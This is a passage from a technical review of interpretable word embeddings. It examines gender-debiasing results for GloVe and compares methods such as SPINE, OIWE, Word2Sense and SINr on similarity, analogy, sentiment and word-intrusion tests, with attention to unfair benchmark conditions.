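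The rest of the space changed. Accuracy on the standard analogy test fell from 70.8% to 68.9%, a much larger difference than would be expected between two ordinary training runs, while five of six similarity scores rose. Some of the change may come from the limit this training puts on the vectors' values, which plain GloVe doesn't have, rather than from the gender terms. Removing the gender direction from finished GloVe vectors left analogy accuracy at 70.8% and lowered the similarity scores by at most 0.8 points. DensRay finds a gender axis by rotating the space, which changes no distances unless the axis is then deleted.

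Information about gender also remained outside the coordinate reserved for it. Zhao and colleagues tested a program that decides whom a pronoun refers to. With plain GloVe, it scored 30.2 points higher on sentences that fit gender stereotypes about jobs than on sentences that contradict them. The gap was 20.5 points with gender-neutral GloVe and 16.1 points after they removed the reserved coordinate. The program may have learned part of the remaining bias from its own training texts.

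Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, took the 500 most male-leaning and the 500 most female-leaning words in plain GloVe, excluding words that are gendered by definition, and had an algorithm sort their vectors into two clusters. The clusters matched the words' original leaning for 100% of words in plain GloVe and 85.6% in gender-neutral GloVe. A classifier trained on 1,000 such words predicted the leaning of 4,000 others with 98.7% accuracy in plain GloVe and 96.5% in gender-neutral GloVe. Gonen and Goldberg do not specify whether they removed the reserved coordinate first, and leaving it in could have raised both gender-neutral figures.

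A neutral word can stop leaning towards *he* or *she* and still keep its old neighbours. *Nurse* may no longer be closer to *she* than to *he*, but it remains close to *receptionist*, *caregiver* and *teacher*. For occupation words, the number of male-leaning neighbours correlated with the word's original lean at 0.82 in plain GloVe and 0.79 in gender-neutral GloVe. Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the method mostly hides bias instead of removing it. The result also suggests that the method largely preserved the neighbourhoods, but this evidence is indirect, because a word's neighbours could all have been replaced by others with the same lean.

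*Gender-preserving Debiasing for Pre-trained Word Embeddings* (2019) notes that gender-neutral GloVe cannot be applied to existing vectors, so anyone who wants to use it needs the corpus.

BiImp can also reserve a dimension for gender, with male words at one end and female words at the other. Şenel and colleagues used it to classify nearly 400,000 short biographies by occupation and compared how often the classifier correctly identified the occupation of men and women in the same job. The average gap was 9.4 percentage points with skip-gram vectors and 8.7 after a post-hoc method removed the gender direction from every word. Combining that method with BiImp's gender dimension reduced the gap to 6.6 points, while overall accuracy fell from 71.7% to 69.7%.

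## What do direct comparisons of the methods show?

Most of the evidence so far compares a method only with the embedding it started from. In the paper that introduced concept-aligned GloVe, Şenel and colleagues also applied the same tests to several other interpretable embeddings, including three that other groups designed to be sparse or non-negative and one built from topics. The results differ widely, partly because the methods differ and partly because the test conditions favoured some methods.

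### Seven embeddings on the same tests

The similarity column averages the correlations over 13 word lists. The sentiment score is the share of film reviews that a classifier labels correctly. The paper gives two sentiment scores for plain GloVe.

| Embedding | Dimensions | Similarity | Semantic analogies | Syntactic analogies | All analogies | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 300 | 0.552 | 78.9% | 64.1% | 71.0% | 72.6% or 77.3% |
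| Concept-aligned GloVe | 300 | 0.579 | 80.0% | 63.5% | 71.2% | 78.3% |
| Sparse coding of GloVe | 3,000 | 0.538 | 64.1% | 46.3% | 54.5% | 77.5% |
| SPINE on GloVe | 1,000 | 0.207 | 17.1% | 8.7% | 12.6% | 74.1% |
| word2vec | 300 | 0.614 | 81.0% | 66.1% | 73.0% | 77.9% |
| OIWE | 300 | 0.519 | 20.0% | 23.4% | 21.8% | 73.5% |
| Word2Sense | 2,250 | 0.570 | 12.9% | 19.4% | 16.5% | 81.3% |

Şenel and colleagues left rotated vectors out of these tests because an orthogonal rotation can't change the scores.

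Concept alignment is the only interpretable method in the table that keeps the analogy score of ordinary vectors. Word2Sense has the second-lowest analogy score but the highest sentiment score, so a method's rank on one test does little to predict its rank on the others. Ordinary word2vec beats every interpretable method on similarity, and its lead over GloVe (0.062) is more than twice the gain from concept alignment (0.027).

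### Why analogies suffer most

Four groups have tested both the original vectors and their sparse codes, each using a different embedding. The totals in the first two rows are averages of semantic and syntactic accuracy, weighted by the number of questions.

| Study | Original vectors | Analogies, original | Analogies, codes | SimLex-999, original | SimLex-999, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | skip-gram | 65.9% | 61.5% | 0.374 | 0.390 |
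| Sun and colleagues | CBOW | 73.6% | 67.3% | 0.388 | 0.391 |
| Şenel and colleagues | GloVe | 71.0% | 54.5% | 0.359 | 0.355 |
| Templeton | fastText | 88% | 65% | – | – |

Analogy accuracy fell every time, by 4 to 23 points, while the similarity score hardly changed, partly because the two tests are scored differently. An error in a cosine affects the similarity score only if it changes the order of two pairs, but in an analogy question the right word has to score higher than every other word in the vocabulary, so, as Templeton notes, even slight noise lowers accuracy a lot. The query *Berlin* minus *Germany* plus *France* also combines the errors of three vectors, which gives it three times the error variance of a single word if those errors are independent and equally large.

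Sparse coding would cause trouble even without noise. Suppose the dense vectors solve the analogy exactly, and the dictionary $D$ rebuilds each of them perfectly from its code $a$. Then

$$D\,(a_{\text{Berlin}} - a_{\text{Germany}} + a_{\text{France}} - a_{\text{Paris}}) = 0$$

If $D$ were invertible, the bracket would have to be zero, and the codes would solve the analogy too. But a dictionary of 3,000 vectors in 300 dimensions maps at least 2,700 independent combinations of codes to zero, so the bracket can be far from zero. For example, the dictionary might have one vector for German cities and another for French cities, with *Berlin* high on the first and *Paris* high on the second. Subtracting *Germany* and adding *France* doesn't move *Berlin*'s high value from the first vector to the second, so the nearest word to the result may well be *Munich*. This fits Templeton's finding that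 vectors rebuilt from the codes did far better on analogies than the codes themselves.

When Park and colleagues required non-negative codes, analogy accuracy fell further, to 51.9%, almost ten points below the ordinary codes, while the SimLex-999 correlation was nearly the same (0.384). An analogy works best if a relation, such as singular to plural, changes the same coordinates by the same amounts in every pair of words. If the change lowers a coordinate by 0.3, every starting word in a non-negative space needs a value of at least 0.3 there, which is hard to achieve when each dimension is supposed to concern only a few words.

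The same restriction probably affects OIWE and Word2Sense, which are also non-negative. Şenel and colleagues credit their method's analogy score to the GloVe objective it retains. But OIWE retains the skip-gram objective and still scores only 22% on the analogy questions, so keeping the objective isn't enough to ensure a good score.

Changes to an embedding affect classifiers less because they learn new weights for each embedding, but sparse coding doesn't reliably improve their accuracy. It raised accuracy on all six classification tasks in the original study by Faruqui and colleagues, but on only two of four in the study by Park and colleagues. In the latter, accuracy rose from 74.1% to 75.1% on sentiment and from 81.2% to 83.6% on noun phrase structure, but fell from 92.0% to 91.0% on question types and from 96.0% to 95.5% on sports newsgroups.

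### Which results are unfair to the losers?

SPINE's similarity score of 0.207 reflects how it was run more than the method itself. When Subramanian and colleagues trained it on 15,000 common words, the correlation on WordSim-353 was 0.648, though they left out 59 of the 353 pairs because a word was missing from their vocabulary. When Şenel and colleagues trained it on 287,847 words, the correlation was 0.173, a discrepancy they point out themselves.

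SPINE's losses are averages over all words, so with the larger vocabulary, about 95% of the training signal comes from words outside the 15,000 most common, while the benchmarks mostly use common words. Vocabulary size may not explain everything, though. Guillot and colleagues trained SPINE on 58,687 words and found a correlation of 0.65 on MEN, against 0.72 for word2vec. They picked the training length that gave the best similarity scores, which Şenel and colleagues did not do.

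OIWE has the opposite problem, since comparing it with GloVe flatters it. It descends from skip-gram, so word2vec is the closer baseline, although Şenel and colleagues don't specify which variant of word2vec they used. Against word2vec, OIWE loses 0.095 on similarity instead of 0.033. This also changes the picture from the original OIWE study, which used the small text8 corpus:

| Test | Skip-gram, text8 | OIWE, text8 | word2vec, Şenel and colleagues | OIWE, full Wikipedia |
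|---|---|---|---|---|
| WordSim-353, similarity pairs | 0.674 | 0.717 | 0.788 | 0.713 |
| MEN | 0.526 | 0.567 | 0.753 | 0.684 |

OIWE was ahead on the small corpus but clearly behind on the large one. Its ban on negative values may help when there is little text but hurt when there is a lot.

Word2Sense had the advantage of more training data. Şenel and colleagues found it too slow to train, so they used published vectors trained on a corpus nearly three times the size of theirs. Its high sentiment score could come from the extra text, the 2,250 dimensions available to the classifier, or the method itself.

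Şenel and colleagues also had the advantage, as any developer does in such a comparison, of tuning their own method. They set their weight $k$ to 0.1 after looking at how it affected readability, similarity and analogies, but ran the other methods with the settings those methods' developers had proposed.

The comparison in several rows depends on which of the two sentiment scores for plain GloVe is used. The higher one, 77.34%, is more believable because plain GloVe scored 77.51% with 200 dimensions and 77.28% with 400. Against that score, concept alignment gains one point, about 17 of 1,743 reviews, which could be chance. Its gain was 0 points with 200 dimensions and 0.12 with 400. SPINE scores slightly above the lower GloVe score but more than three points below the higher one.

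The study compares the methods' readability only by SEMCAT score, since its human judges saw only plain and concept-aligned GloVe. Concept alignment scored well above sparse coding, SPINE, OIWE, Word2Sense and a parsimax rotation. But SEMCAT favours methods trained on word lists, and the ranking also depends on the settings. With a minimum group size of ten instead of five, simply projecting GloVe onto the thesaurus category averages scored 54.0, compared with 45.9 for concept alignment, even though the projection badly distorts the cosine similarities.

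### People and distance ratios disagree about sparse vectors

Faruqui and colleagues found that people spotted the intruder word more often in sparse vectors (71%) than in dense ones (57%). Park and colleagues found the reverse using the distance ratio, which for skip-gram was 1.258 for the original vectors and 1.089 for the sparse ones.

*Interpretable Neural Embedding with Sparse Words Self-Representation* (Xia and Zhu, 2023) reports a third result, using the same ratio but with straight-line distance instead of cosine distance. The next table shows both ratios alongside the human scores from the SPINE study. The word2vec rows include skip-gram.

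| Vectors | People, % correct | Ratio, cosine distance | Ratio, straight-line distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 23 | 1.095 | 0.99 |
| GloVe, sparse coding | 28 | 1.050 | 1.12 |
| GloVe, SPINE | 68 | – | 1.25 |
| word2vec | 26 | 1.258 | 0.98 |
| word2vec, sparse coding | 42 | 1.089 | 1.08 |
| word2vec, SPINE | 75 | – | 1.28 |

With straight-line distance, the order matches the human one. (Xia and Zhu's printed formulas swap the two averages in the ratio, which would reverse the order, but their text defines them the usual way.) The three columns come from different vocabularies, and the word vectors in the cosine column were trained separately, so the columns differ in more than the choice of distance.

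People judge a dimension only by the meanings of its top words, but the ratio also depends on the distances between those words' vectors, which sparse coding changes.

Suppose five top words have cosines of 0.5 with each other and 0.1 with the intruder. The ratio of the intruder's cosine distance to the distance among the top words is $0.9/0.5 = 1.8$. Now suppose sparse coding puts the same five words at the top of a dimension, but they share few other dimensions, so their cosines with each other fall to 0.2 and their cosines with the intruder fall to 0. The ratio drops to $1/0.8 = 1.25$, although a person would see the same six words and give the same answer. Sparse codes often have lower cosines than the vectors they came from, so the ratio can be low even if the top words are well matched.

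Straight-line distance has a different flaw because long vectors are far from everything. If two top words have vectors of length 3 and a cosine of 0.3, and an intruder has a vector of length 1 perpendicular to both, the top words are 3.55 apart but the intruder is only 3.16 from each. The ratio of the intruder's distance to the distance between the top words is 0.89, although by cosine the top words are much more similar to each other than to the intruder. Words with a high value on a dimension tend to have long vectors, which may be why the dense embeddings score slightly below 1.

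Differences in which dimensions were tested could also explain some of the conflict. Faruqui and colleagues tested the 25 dimensions with the highest variance in each embedding, while Park and colleagues averaged over all dimensions. But Subramanian and colleagues sampled 300 dimensions at random and still found that sparse coding helped. The improvement was clear for word2vec, but for GloVe it was only about 16 more correct answers out of 300, which could be chance. Templeton found a much larger gain for fastText, from 31% to 77%.

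On balance, the human results are more convincing, because readability depends on what people can understand. Sparse coding makes dimensions easier to read, but the size of the improvement varies widely between studies. Park and colleagues' comparison of rotated and unrotated vectors is still sound, because rotation doesn't change distances. Their conclusion that rotated vectors are also more interpretable than sparse ones has much weaker support. A fairer automatic test would take the top words from each method and measure all distances in the same space, such as the original one. A word intrusion test on rotated and sparse versions of the same embedding would be better still.

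### Comparisons by other groups

Nearly all of these studies were done by people promoting their own methods. The closest to an outside check on SPINE is by Prouteau and colleagues, who developed SINr, the method based on word communities. Over ten runs on the British National Corpus, SPINE's average correlation on WordSim-353 was 0.57, compared with 0.65 for word2vec and 0.62 for SINr. The 0.08 gap between SPINE and word2vec is larger than the gap of about 0.06 in SPINE's own study, but much smaller than the large drop in the comparison by Şenel and colleagues.

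Prouteau and colleagues also had an algorithm sort words into clusters and compared these with human categories such as birds, vehicles and vegetables. They scored the clusters by purity, the share of words that belong to the most common category in their cluster. On a set of 200 nouns in 17 categories, purity was 0.83 for word2vec, 0.77 for SPINE and 0.76 for SINr. Both interpretable methods scored lower than word2vec on four of five such sets. Training took about eight minutes for word2vec, nine for SINr and ten hours for SPINE.

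The same paper reports a word intrusion test in French, which its authors believe is the first on a large French corpus. They trained SPINE and SINr on 330 million words of news, with a vocabulary of 323,000 words, and tested 200 dimensions of each model. Nineteen master's students saw three top words from a dimension and an intruder. They could name the intruder, or say that they were torn between two words, that all the words seemed to belong together, or that they saw no connection.

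| Answer | SPINE | SINr |
|---|---|---|
| Named the right intruder | 36% | 35% |
| Torn between two words, one of them right | 20% | 25% |
| Found all the words consistent | 1% | 2% |
| Named the wrong word | 14% | 12% |
| Torn between two wrong words | 10% | 11% |
| Saw no connection | 19% | 15% |

SPINE and SINr are about equally readable. Among the French answers that named a single word, 72% were right for SPINE and 74% for SINr. SPINE's overall 36% in French is not directly comparable with the 68% and 75% in English, because the English judges had to choose a word every time. Other differences, including the much larger vocabulary and the removal of most names, could also raise or lower the score.

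Prouteau and colleagues compare SINr's total of 62% for the first three rows with the 26% for word2vec in the SPINE study. That comparison is unfair because it counts hesitation as success for only one method. The two studies also used different languages and different numbers of words per question. The French test included no dense embedding, so it can't show how much either method improves on one.

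Many recent comparisons, such as the search tests that Clavié and colleagues published in 2026, concern embeddings of whole texts instead of words. These tests again produce a benchmark score, in this case for how well a system finds documents.

### Has anyone counted the neighbours?

None of the word-embedding comparisons above reports how many nearest neighbours a word keeps, or how much the Gram matrix changes, when an interpretable embedding replaces the original. Prouteau and colleagues came closest by training each method ten times and measuring the share of a word's neighbours that differed between two runs. That share was mostly above 0.8 for SPINE, between 0.38 and 0.50 for word2vec, and lowest for SINr.

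These figures compare a method with itself, but they put a lower limit on what SPINE changes. Let $d(A,B)$ be the share of a word's neighbours that differ between embeddings $A$ and $B$. This measure obeys the triangle inequality, so for two word2vec runs $W_1$ and $W_2$ and the SPINE versions $S_1$ and $S_2$ made from them,

$$d(S_1,S_2) \le d(S_1,W_1) + d(W_1,W_2) + d(W_2,S_2)$$

If the left side is 0.8 and $d(W_1,W_2)$ is at most 0.5, the other two terms add up to at least 0.3. SPINE must therefore have replaced at least 15% of the original neighbours on average. If all the SPINE models came from a single word2vec run, the minimum would be 40%. The true share is probably well above the minimum, since the changes would have to line up perfectly to reach it.

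SPINE's dimensions seem to be no more stable than its neighbours. Xia and Zhu trained it twice and report that the top five dimensions overlapped by only 7%. They don't explain how they matched dimensions between the runs. If they matched them by position, the overlap would be low even if both runs had produced the same dimensions in a different order.

SINr is much more consistent between runs. Prouteau and colleagues compared the communities from ten runs using normalised mutual information, which is 1 for identical groupings. The average was 0.96 on the British National Corpus and 0.97 on a smaller American one, so SINr's dimensions largely reappear after retraining. That makes it easier to rely on a dimension's meaning, but the comparison doesn't measure how closely SINr's neighbours match those in word2vec.
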